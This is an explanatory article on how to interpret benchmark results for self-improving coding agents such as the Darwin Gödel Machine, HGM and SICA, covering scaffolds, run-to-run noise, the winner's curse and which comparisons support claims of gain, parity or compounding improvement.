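# Which comparisons support which conclusions about agent self-improvement

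## How an agent rewrites itself and how the result is scored

In agent self-improvement, an AI agent changes its own code, prompts or tools, and test scores determine which changed versions are kept. The idea is much older than the language models that now carry it out. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces it through I. J. Good's 1966 speculation about machines that design better machines to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Such proofs are not feasible for practical software, so current systems test each change by running the changed agent on automatically graded tasks and counting how many it solves.

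### The model and the scaffold

A language model takes in text and outputs text. On its own, it cannot open files or run programs, and it keeps nothing between calls. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the code that provides these abilities. It sends the model its instructions, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and determines when to stop. The model and scaffold together are the agent. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can change itself by retraining θ, which is slow and expensive, or by editing Σ, which is quick and easy to undo.

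The scaffold affects scores because it determines what the model reads and how its output becomes actions. For example, if the editor can only overwrite whole files, the model has to reproduce every other line of a long file correctly to change one. Early scaffolds differed greatly in these respects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software repair tasks under an early retrieval-based scaffold and 28.3% under a later one called CodeR. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on a public leaderboard under nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the same 500 tasks. These leaderboard results are observational, since different teams made the entries at different dates and with different amounts of effort. Even three entries that paired this model with the same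 named scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

Among newer models, the effect of the scaffold varies. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on a repaired version of that benchmark. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. One of the scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a shell, yet it was never the worst by a significant margin. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve 95% or more of these tasks, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help, but GLM-5.3's results also barely changed on the 51 hardest tasks, where it solved 43, 44 and 44. The scaffold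 had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. There is therefore no general figure for how much a scaffold helps, because the gain depends on the model, the tasks and how bad the worst scaffold in the comparison is.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits Σ and leaves θ unchanged. Each run starts from a single seed agent, from which all later versions descend. In the main experiment, the seed agent is a Python program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, a shell and a file editor that can only show, create or overwrite whole files. Its single prompt gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and how to run the project's tests. The designers kept the agent this simple so that improvement would be easy to see.

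From there the system repeats a cycle, the self-improvement loop. It first draws a parent from an archive that holds every working agent made so far. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

[1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + n)]

where α is the fraction of test tasks it has solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The left-hand factor favours high scorers and the right-hand one favours agents that have had few offspring. An agent at 50% with no children has weight 0.5, and one at 20% with no children has weight 0.047. Once the stronger agent has nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be picked. No agent short of a perfect score ever drops to zero.

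A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent. It receives the parent's source code, the log of a task the parent failed, the patch the parent submitted for it, and the task's hidden tests with their results. The parent had no access to the tests or results while working. o1 is prompted to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not specific to any project, and to phrase it as a feature request that a software engineer could implement. Zhang and colleagues manually checked the logs and modified code for signs that the hidden tests had leaked into the agents as memorized answers, and found none.

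The parent then handles the feature request like any other programming task, except that it edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child. The DGM's improver, meaning whatever proposes the changes, is so a combination of o1, which picks the change, and the parent, which writes it. In the SWE-bench run, the edits included an editor that shows a range of lines and replaces a single string, a check that rejects a patch if it is empty or touches only test files, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose among them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, lists another edit, a record of what earlier attempts tried and why they failed.

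The system then scores the child, which accounts for most of the expense. Running one agent on 60 of these tasks cost about $350, so the system tests children in stages. Each child first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it can still edit code. Only 51.3% of the children could, and the system discards the rest. Those that remain get 50 more tasks. A child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140, for 200 in all. A child doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive, and the line of descent that led to the best agent includes two versions that scored below their parents.

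The SWE-bench run went through 80 rounds, took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The paper reports the highest-scoring agent in the archive at the end of the run as the final agent. The models stayed fixed throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, which no agent could edit. A second run used other tasks and fewer stages of testing, with 10 tasks and then 50. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini solved the tasks in that run, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote the edits.

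### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of automatically graded tasks, and an agent's score is the share of tasks it solves. The DGM runs used two benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from twelve open-source Python projects, chosen after professional developers screened out unfair ones. The agent gets the issue and the code but not the tests. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes the tests that the original human fix turned from failing to passing, as well as the tests that check whether anything else broke.

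According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, Polyglot consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Its public leaderboard shows the test results after a failed first attempt and allows a second, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt.

SWE-bench Verified has since become less accepted as a measure of the newest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them. The leading models could also reproduce some of the human fixes from memory. Both problems probably distort a single agent's score more than a comparison of two agents on the same model, because both agents have the same memorised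 fixes and face the same faulty tests.

A subtler trouble is that the same agent, run again on the same tasks, gets a different score. Suppose it solves task i with probability p_i, and the tasks are independent. Over n tasks, the variance of its score is then

(1/n²) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

Tasks that it always solves or always fails contribute nothing. Those that could go either way contribute most.

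In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next word), running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help, because rounding and the way servers group requests still vary from run to run.

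One case shows how small a difference can change a run's result. Two runs on a task in the web framework Django produced the same first 93 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the 94th, one run went on to "search for" a class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run then searched only one file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

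The typical standard deviation in these experiments was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at that level, reliably detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and a gain of 1 point takes 36. A gain of 10 points can show up in a single run. Those figures are for 500 tasks. If the tasks are similarly uncertain, the standard deviation rises to about 2.4 points on 200 tasks and 4.3 on 60. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a run that scored 0.733 on 15 tasks from a customer-service benchmark and an identical rerun that scored 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

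Chance can also look like a scaffold effect. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds around GPT-4o on 300 tasks. The best solved 49%, at least one of the five solved 61%, and all five solved 17%. Chance may account for a good part of this pattern, though it could also reflect different strengths among the scaffolds. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested varied between runs even with its scaffold unchanged: it solved 34% of tasks per attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts, and 16% in all five.

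### Selection tasks and held-out tasks

Noise distorts results more when scores decide which agents survive. If forty agents of exactly equal ability are each scored once, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will on average be between 8 and 9 points above the true value, even though the agent that earned it is no better than the rest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) discusses it alongside the related problem of overfitting, in which repeated selection on one set of tasks favours changes that suit those tasks in particular. Rerunning the chosen agent on the same tasks corrects for luck but not for overfitting, because an overfitted agent really is better on those tasks but may not be better on any others.

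An agent can be scored on selection tasks, whose scores helped decide which changes or versions to keep, or on held-out tasks, which played no part in any choice during the run. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had language models improve the scaffolds of other agents, and in 115 of 162 runs the final version scored lower on separate test tasks than the best score seen during the search. Some of this drop may come from differences between the two sets of tasks, which the data cannot separate from overfitting.

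All 200 tasks in the DGM's SWE-bench run are selection tasks, including the last 140, because their scores helped decide which agent ranked highest. The tasks come from only three of the benchmark's twelve projects: Django, Sphinx and Astropy.

Held-out tasks and repeated runs can make an agent's score accurate, but a single score cannot show improvement. That takes a subtraction:

improvement = score of the final agent − score of the baseline

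with both agents on the same tasks. The baseline is whichever agent or procedure the final agent is up against. When Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, the 20% belongs to the seed agent, with its shell and its whole-file editor. Put an agent built by professional engineers in its place, or the best agent that 80 rounds of edits by a never-changing improver can produce, and the final agent's 50% stays where it is while the difference takes a new value and answers a different question.

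## Four claims about self-improvement and which follows from which

Papers on self-improving agents make four main claims: that the final agent beats its seed, that it matches a human-built agent, that it beats every available rival, and that its improvements help it improve further. Writing these claims in symbols shows that they are mostly independent, though a reader who accepts one can easily come to believe another. Where one claim does follow from another, it does so only under conditions that a paper may not meet.

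### The claims in symbols

Let U(a) be agent a's expected score with a stated set of tasks, model and budget. "Expected" means averaged over many reruns, so U contains no run-to-run noise, although a paper can only estimate U. The tasks, model and budget are part of the definition, so changing any of them makes U a different function, even if the paper still calls it "SWE-bench score". *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) also uses the letter U, for an agent's average success over all tasks.

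Write s for the seed agent, f for the final agent, h for a named human-built agent and R for a stated set of rival agents. Three of the claims are then short:

- Seed claim: U(f) > U(s)
- Parity claim: U(f) ≥ U(h) − d, where d is a margin fixed in advance (the section on parity with human-built agents covers how to choose it)
- Best-agent claim: U(f) > U(r) for every r in R

The seed claim is only about the agent's own starting point. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents improve machine-learning code, states the same restriction explicitly. Its baseline is the original code, run with the same hardware and time, and it makes no claim about the level of human performance.

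The compounding claim needs more notation. Let a₀, a₁, …, aₙ be the versions that a run keeps, from the seed to the final agent, and let I₀, I₁, …, Iₙ be the improvers in use at those points. Let g(x, I) be the expected gain in U when improver I works on a starting agent x with a fixed budget. The compounding claim is that U(a₀) < U(a₁) < … < U(aₙ), and that the differences

g(x, I₁) − g(x, I₀), g(x, I₂) − g(x, I₁), …

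are positive and growing. It needs a stated horizon n, because a percentage score has a ceiling. From a starting agent at 20%, an improver whose gain rises by 1 point, then 2, then 3 has room for only twelve such steps.

The starting agent x has to be the same throughout, since some agents are easier to improve than others. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives a two-state example. Agents A and B both score zero, but any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If a run uses its early improver on A and its later one on B, the gain grows by 0.7 even though the two improvers are equally good. An accelerating score curve therefore doesn't by itself establish compounding.

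### Testing the entailments

The invented cases below use a parity margin of d = 2. "Best rival" is the highest-scoring agent in R. R includes the seed in every case except the last.

| Invented case | Seed | Final | Human-built | Best rival | Beats seed | Parity | Beats best | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 20 | 50 | 51 | 70 | yes | yes | no | unknown |
| Strong seed, no progress | 52 | 50 | 51 | 70 | no | yes | no | no |
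| One good rewrite | 66 | 71 | 51 | 70 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Weak seed, improver gets better by growing amounts | 5 | 20 | 51 | 70 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Seed missing from R | 75 | 71 | 51 | 70 | no | yes | yes | no |

The large-gain case resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench result. Zhang and colleagues describe their final agent, which scored 50%, as comparable to the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but still behind closed-source agents. A reader could not have inferred either comparison from the seed claim alone.

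Beating the best rival guarantees every claim below it if, and only if, R includes both the human-built agent and the seed. If the seed is missing, a run can make its agent worse and still beat every rival, as in the last row. If the human-built agent is missing, a final agent that scores 50 can beat rivals at 45 and 49 while the human-built agent scores 60.

Real comparisons use restricted sets like this. Wang and colleagues compared their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which picks parents by how well their descendants perform, with two other self-improvement methods, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) introduced in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. HGM came first, but the comparison included no human-built agent. In a separate experiment on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM's agent solved 61.4% using GPT-5 mini. It ranked above every human-designed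 GPT-5 mini agent on the leaderboard. When agents using other models were included, it was in the top ten but not first.

Parity with a human-built agent does not imply a gain, because the seed may already have been at that level. HGM's test on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, is close to such a case. With GPT-5 mini, the human-built SWE-agent solved 47.6%, HGM's final agent 49.0% and its seed 44.0%. If parity means scoring within 4 points, the seed had it before the run began. On the 207 tasks that are not also in SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 39.6%, 40.1% and 34.8% respectively, so the seed would have parity with a margin of 5 points. The run did improve the agent, but the seed already accounted for most of its "human-level" performance.

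There is one condition under which parity does imply a gain. If the seed starts more than d below the human-built agent, then

U(f) ≥ U(h) − d > U(s)

and the seed claim follows. A paper that reports parity should therefore give the seed's score as well, since the reader can't otherwise tell whether the run achieved anything.

Neither compounding nor beating outside agents implies the other. In the weak-seed row, the improver gets better by growing amounts and the agent quadruples its score, but the agent still ends 31 points below the human-built one. It might catch up if the trend continued, but that is a forecast beyond the stated horizon. In the one-good-rewrite row, a single change lifts the agent past every rival, and no later change helps. Averaging over reruns removes luck in scoring from U, but not luck in what the improver proposed.

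A published result follows much the same pattern. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for machine-learning research. On the selection tasks, the seed agent scored 0.703, a human-built production agent 0.749 and the final agent 0.778. The run accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, so the gain was more than one lucky change. But the human-built agent did all the rewriting and never changed. When Srikanth and colleagues later gave that role to one of the discovered agents, three runs ended at an average of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the human-built agent. They called the comparison inconclusive. AIDE² therefore produced an agent that beats a strong human-built one, but it has not been shown to produce a better improver.

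One could try to derive the compounding claim from the seed claim by adding a premise. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding tasks should also get better at rewriting itself. The argument is plausible for coding agents, but *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that it does not hold in other domains, because getting better at another kind of task does not by itself make an agent better at editing code.

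Even for coding, the link between an agent's task scores and its ability to produce better agents appears weak. Wang and colleagues checked whether the scores that other methods use to pick parents predict the best result among an agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA's measure and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Scores from so few tasks are noisy, which probably lowered both correlations somewhat. Even a perfect correlation would show only that better coders are better improvers, and not that the gains grow with each round of improvement.

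The seed claim is the weakest of the four, with qualifications. The best-agent claim implies it if the seed is in R, and parity implies it if the seed started more than d below the human-built agent. Compounding, as defined here, also implies it, because a chain of rising scores ends above where it began. The seed claim implies none of the other three. It is also the only claim whose baseline the designers build themselves, and they can make that baseline easier to beat by starting with a simple seed.

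The other three claims are stronger, but they cannot all be ranked against one another. The best-agent claim is stronger than parity when R contains the human-built agent. Compounding does not imply either of these claims, and neither implies compounding. Showing parity or the best-agent claim therefore does not establish compounding, and vice versa.

### Who the rival is and how the gain came about

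The two branches correspond to two questions about a result. One is whom the final agent beats: its seed, an agent built by people or the best rival in some set. The other concerns the process that produced it, such as whether gains build up and whether the improver gets better. Chen and colleagues divide the process question much more finely than the single word "compounding" does. They use their scheme, published in October 2026, for a census of the literature that a later section covers. It has five claims:

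- Product: the final agent beats the initial one, U(f) > U(s).
- Accumulation: held-out scores rise over the successive versions that the run keeps.
- Repeatability: the loop produces gains again when someone reruns it from the same start.
- Improver gain: a later improver gains more than an earlier one from the same starting agent with the same budget, which a swap test can check.
- Compounding: those improver gains grow over a stated horizon.

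Chen and colleagues' product claim is the seed claim with three conditions on the evidence: held-out tasks, equal evaluation budgets, and a grader that does not share the errors of the grader that guided the run. Their compounding claim requires only that improver gains grow, whereas the fourth claim above also requires the agents to keep improving.

Repeatability is the only one of the four claims that is about the loop rather than any one agent. Wang and colleagues write the aim of a self-improvement method as E[U(f)], the expected value of U for the final agent over all the runs the method might produce. A single run gives one sample of U(f). If half of a method's runs end at 20 and half at 50, a paper that happens to report a run ending at 50 makes a true product claim about its agent, but E[U(f)] is 35.

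Chen and colleagues call the five claims "distinct rather than nested", as small examples show. Suppose three reruns all go from 20 to 35, down to 30 and then up to 50. The gain repeats, but it does not accumulate at every step. Another run may climb steadily through 20, 30, 40 and 50 while every rerun of it stays at 20, so its gain accumulates but is not repeatable. An improver that never changes can deliver a better product with gains that accumulate and repeat, so these three results together are not evidence of an improver gain.

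An improver gain does not imply a better product. Suppose the early improver makes an agent 4 points worse and the later one makes the same agent only 1 point worse. The later improver is better by 3 points, but both make the agent worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that the revised improver produces a positive gain of its own, in addition to an advantage over the old one.

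A better improver does not imply compounding either. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describe a test of MetaRSI, a system that revises its own improvement procedure. Starting from the same system, the revised improver gained 7.2 points in the next round and the original gained 4.9. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, and the gain per round shrank for both. This is good evidence that the revised improver is better in this setting. Showing compounding would require a series of such comparisons, each with a newer improver and a larger advantage than the last.

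The baselines for all five claims come from inside the project: the initial agent, an earlier version, another run of the same loop or an earlier improver. Chen and colleagues also discuss an outside comparison, with what the same resources would achieve without recursion, for example by taking the best of many attempts. This helps establish what caused a gain, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with one that engineers built or with the strongest agent on the market, so the parity and best-agent claims have to be added to the scheme.

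The two questions can also be combined, because an improver, like a final agent, can be compared with a human-built rival. In the AIDE² test, the agent that had driven the original run was also the human-built rival, so the same six runs compared a discovered improver with both its predecessor and human engineering. If a project's first improver were weak, a later one could outperform it without outperforming a human-built rival.

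### Comparing two gains through a shared seed

Suppose one paper reports that agent A beats the seed by 30 points, and another that agent B beats the seed by 25. It is tempting to conclude that A is 5 points better than B. The reasoning is valid if both papers measured the same thing:

[U(A) − U(s)] − [U(B) − U(s)] = U(A) − U(B)

Subtracting one agent's gain from the other's cancels the seed's score, leaving the difference between their final scores. Medical statisticians use the same cancellation to compare two drugs tested against the same placebo in separate trials. It requires both gains to be measured with the same seed, tasks, model and budget. If A went from 20 to 50 and B from 45 to 70, A has the larger gain (30 points against 25), but B is the better agent by 20 points.

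Changing only the model can change the measured gain. Zhang and colleagues ran the same two agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed and its final agent, on 200 SWE-bench tasks with three different models. The gain was 30 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 with o3-mini (23.0% to 33.0%) and 40.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (19.0% to 59.5%). If one paper reported only the o3-mini gain and another only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet gain, their results would differ by about 30 points even though both had tested the same two scaffolds.

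The published results for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine were obtained under conditions that differed in many ways at once. Robeyns and colleagues report that SICA rose from 17% to 53%, a gain of 36 points, against 30 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main model, but SICA also had a reasoning sub-agent that ran on o3-mini. SICA's seed already had several sub-agents and a monitor that checked whether it was stuck, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed was much simpler. SICA ran on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 300 seconds each. The two loops also selected for different things, because half the weight in SICA's measure of a good agent went to low cost and speed.

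Wang and colleagues removed most of these differences. They gave SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM the same models, the same limit of 800 task evaluations, and the same seed, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. SICA gained 10 points, the Darwin Gödel Machine 13.3 and HGM 16.7, so the order of the first two reversed. This is weak evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine is the better method, because each method beat the next by only two tasks out of 60 and SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 evaluations. On Polyglot, where Wang and colleagues report no such breakdown, the order was the same, with gains of 5.1, 6.8 and 10.2 points. The reversal does show that comparing 36 with 30 was not a sound way to rank the methods.

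Conditions that papers mention only in passing can also matter. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) points to task order and feedback. Order matters because an agent that learns as it goes can use earlier tasks to solve later ones. The feedback may be a reference answer, a test result or another model's opinion.

Comparing final scores instead of gains does not solve the problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists final SWE-bench scores of 53%, 50%, 56.7% and 78.3% for four self-improvement systems, but it describes them as using different subsets and models. A seed agent with a newer model can outscore an older system's final agent. The seed in HGM's larger run, using GPT-5 mini, scored 53.2% on the full SWE-bench Verified, which is more than the Darwin Gödel Machine reached on its 200 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*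 (2026) reports a similar result on web-browsing tasks. Its GPT-5-mini agent scored 55.3% without self-improvement, compared with 53.9% for the self-improved agents of earlier work.

Even when every condition matches, an indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between identical runs on 500 tasks. With that much noise, a direct comparison of A and B involves two noisy scores, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. An indirect comparison involves four noisy scores, because each paper also scored the seed, and the standard deviation rises to 3.0 points. A 5-point lead is therefore 2.4 standard deviations in the direct comparison but 1.7 in the indirect one.

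Even without noise, a chain of parity claims may not establish parity between the first and last agents, because the differences allowed at each step can add up. With a margin of 2 points, an agent scoring 50 has parity with one scoring 52, which has parity with one scoring 54, but the first and last are 4 points apart.

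## A gain over the starting agent

The best-known results in agent self-improvement, such as the DGM's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, are gains over a seed. Such gains, however large, can establish the seed claim but none of the other three.

### What the subtraction leaves out

The gain is U(f) − U(s), the final agent's expected score minus the seed's. The experimenters write the seed's code and set the model, the time limit and the tasks, all of which affect its score. In *Harness Compass*, for instance, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started from a scaffold whose only tool was a shell. They also switched off the model's extended reasoning, because reasoning raises scores by itself and could have masked gains from the scaffold. That is a reasonable way to study scaffolds, but it probably lowered the seed's score.

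The gain is the final agent's score minus the seed's score, so a weaker seed gives a larger gain for the same final agent. If the final agent solves 50% of the tasks, it has gained 5 percentage points over a seed that solves 45% and 45 points over a seed that solves 5%.

A weaker seed may lower the final score, since it has to write the first edits, but the reported gain still grows unless the final score drops by at least as much as the starting score. If a run from 40% ends at 55% and a run from 20% ends at 50%, the weaker seed lowers the final score by 5 points and raises the reported gain by 15 points.

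The gain depends only on the scores of the starting agent and the improved agent, not on how well a human-built agent scores or whether the improver got better during the run.

The table below lists the main published gains. Some come from a successor to HGM that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM). In HGM, each edit responds to one failed attempt at a task. MGM can also compare one agent's logs on two tasks, or two agents' logs on the same task, before making an edit.

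| System | Model solving the tasks | Tasks | Seed (%) | Final (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 17 | 53 | 36 |
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 from SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| HGM | GPT-5 mini | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 40.0 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| HGM | GPT-5 mini | all 500 of SWE-bench Verified | 53.2 | 61.4 | 8.2 |
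| HarnessCompass | GPT-5.4 | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 54.0 | 66.0 | 12.0 |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3 | 78.3 | 10.0 |
| DGM | o3-mini | all 225 of Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from Polyglot | 50.8 | 93.2 | 42.4 |

These are all selection tasks, except that the DGM's Polyglot figure also covers about 175 tasks that its run did not use.

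On SWE-bench Verified, the gain tends to be smaller when the seed is stronger. This pattern is only suggestive because the rows differ in model, tasks and budget. MGM also made its largest gain from a seed that already solved half of the Polyglot tasks. Even HGM's two runs do not isolate the effect of the seed. For the second run, Wang and colleagues removed the seed's file editor, leaving only a shell, raised the time limit from one hour to five, used all 500 tasks, and allowed 8,000 task evaluations instead of 800. The seed scored 13.2 points higher and the gain was half as large, but any of these changes could have contributed.

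### How far a seed holds a model back

Changing only the model while keeping both agents fixed gives cleaner evidence. On SWE-bench, the DGM's edits raised the score by only 10 points with o3-mini but by 40.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored a point lower than its predecessor with the seed's scaffold but 9.5 points higher with the final one. The seed apparently limited the newer model more, so part of the larger gain comes from removing that limit.

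On Polyglot, the same seed was much less of a handicap for the Claude models. The edits from the DGM's Polyglot run raised o3-mini's score by 16.5 points, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Each Claude gain is about three tasks out of 225, which is well within the noise of a single run. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, although Zhang and colleagues present them as support for that claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the seed's scaffold also scored higher than o3-mini with the final one, so switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have raised the score slightly more than the whole run did. One likely reason for the small gains is that a Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing a single file from scratch, so an editor that overwrites whole files is not much of a handicap.

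SICA's results on reasoning questions show how low a baseline can be. Robeyns and colleagues ran it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and saw little improvement. With high reasoning effort, the o3-mini model alone scores 87% and 79% on these tests, an average of 83%. The agent system averaged 76%, even though it could pass questions to o3-mini. Such an agent could gain several points over the starting agent and still only match one of its own components.

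### Features that engineers had already built

Three of the DGM's best-known edits let its agents view a range of lines in a file, edit by string replacement, and make several attempts and have a model choose among them. Human-built agents could already do all three. SWE-agent, from 2024, showed files in windows of lines and let the model replace a range of them. Anthropic's scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the DGM's SWE-bench run, could show a range of lines and edit by string replacement. Agentless, also from 2024, generated many patches and chose among them using tests and a majority vote. Some of the results Anthropic reported when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a few months before the DGM paper appeared, used a scoring model to rank several attempts.

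The seed agent could already view part of a file. The model read a description of the shell tool that included a command for printing lines 10 to 25, so the new editor only made this easier. The routine with several attempts differs in that it also uses more compute on each task, which the next section covers.

SICA made a similar repair during its run. The seed had sub-agents but could change a file only by overwriting it, and SICA soon added an editor that worked with ranges and with diffs, which specify only the lines to change. So even an elaborate seed can have one serious weakness that is easy to fix.

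Part of both gains therefore comes from bringing a deliberately limited agent up to what was already ordinary practice. The seed claim still holds, since an agent that acquires a good editor is better than it was, but there is less reason to think the run discovered something engineers had missed. To find out how much the run adds beyond ordinary practice, one could start the same loop from a seed that already has all three features.

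### Why experimenters start with a simple agent

Zhang and colleagues said they used a simple seed because improvement shows clearly from one. That is a good reason when the claim is a gain over the seed, since a seed with plenty of room to improve allows larger gains, which take fewer runs to detect. By the noise estimates of Bjarnason and colleagues, one run of each agent can be enough to detect a 10-point gain on 500 tasks, while a 1-point gain takes 36 runs of each. At the DGM's cost of about $350 per 60 tasks, those 72 runs would cost roughly $210,000, almost ten times as much as the self-improvement run.

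A simple seed also makes it easier to separate what the loop added from what the seed already contained. The HarnessCompass seed had no memory, sub-agents or stored skills, so Zhang and colleagues point out that any such component in a later version must have come from the loop. Wang and colleagues removed HGM's file editor for a similar reason. They wanted to build as few of their own design choices as possible into the seed.

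These reasons are enough to show that a loop can improve an agent and to trace what it added. They do not support the parity or best-agent claims, which depend on agents outside the run. They also do not show whether the loop would much improve a strong agent, which no longer has the obvious faults.

A simple seed can still perform well. HGM's shell-only seed scored 53.2% on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, and some newer models do about as well with only a shell as with a much richer scaffold. The seed's score is therefore a better indication of its strength than a description of its tools.

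One remedy is to score results against a second fixed reference point as well as the start. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested agents on 36 tasks that each began with working but deliberately suboptimal code. Each task also had an expert's solution, and the score, from 0 to 1, measured the agent's result relative to both the starting code and that solution. A weak start still makes progress easier on such a scale, but the score also shows how far the result falls short of the expert's.

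### How a loop can report a gain without improving anything

Even the claim that an agent improved on its seed needs more than a higher score on the selection tasks, because the winner's curse produces a gain by itself. Chen and colleagues show this with a "null loop", which scores a seed and N proposals on a fixed set of tasks and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. Suppose every proposal has the seed's true ability, and each measured score is that ability plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ.

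Among the first i scores, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the newest one sets a record with probability 1/i. The seed's score comes first, and the expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

For 80 proposals, this comes to about 4.0. The loop will typically report about four improvements, none of them real.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in the best score is

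σ × m(N + 1)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. Take 60 tasks and agents that solve each with a probability of 50%. The standard error is then

σ = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 points. Since m(81) is about 2.43, the expected spurious gain is 6.5 × 2.43, or about 16 points. The run would report a rise from about 50% to about 66%, although on held-out tasks the expected gain is zero.

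A plot of the best score so far would look like learning. It would rise by about 10 points over the first 10 proposals, reach a gain of 14 after 40 and flatten out near 16 after 80. Such a curve can never fall, so its steady rise is not evidence of improvement. The spurious gain grows slowly with more proposals, reaching a little over 20 points after 800. Using four times as many tasks would halve the spurious gain.

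### Why the spurious gain is usually smaller

In most real runs, luck adds less than 16 points, mainly because the errors are not independent. Every candidate faces the same tasks. If the 60 tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, including the seed's, and the differences stay the same. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, the expected gain shrinks to

σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(N + 1)

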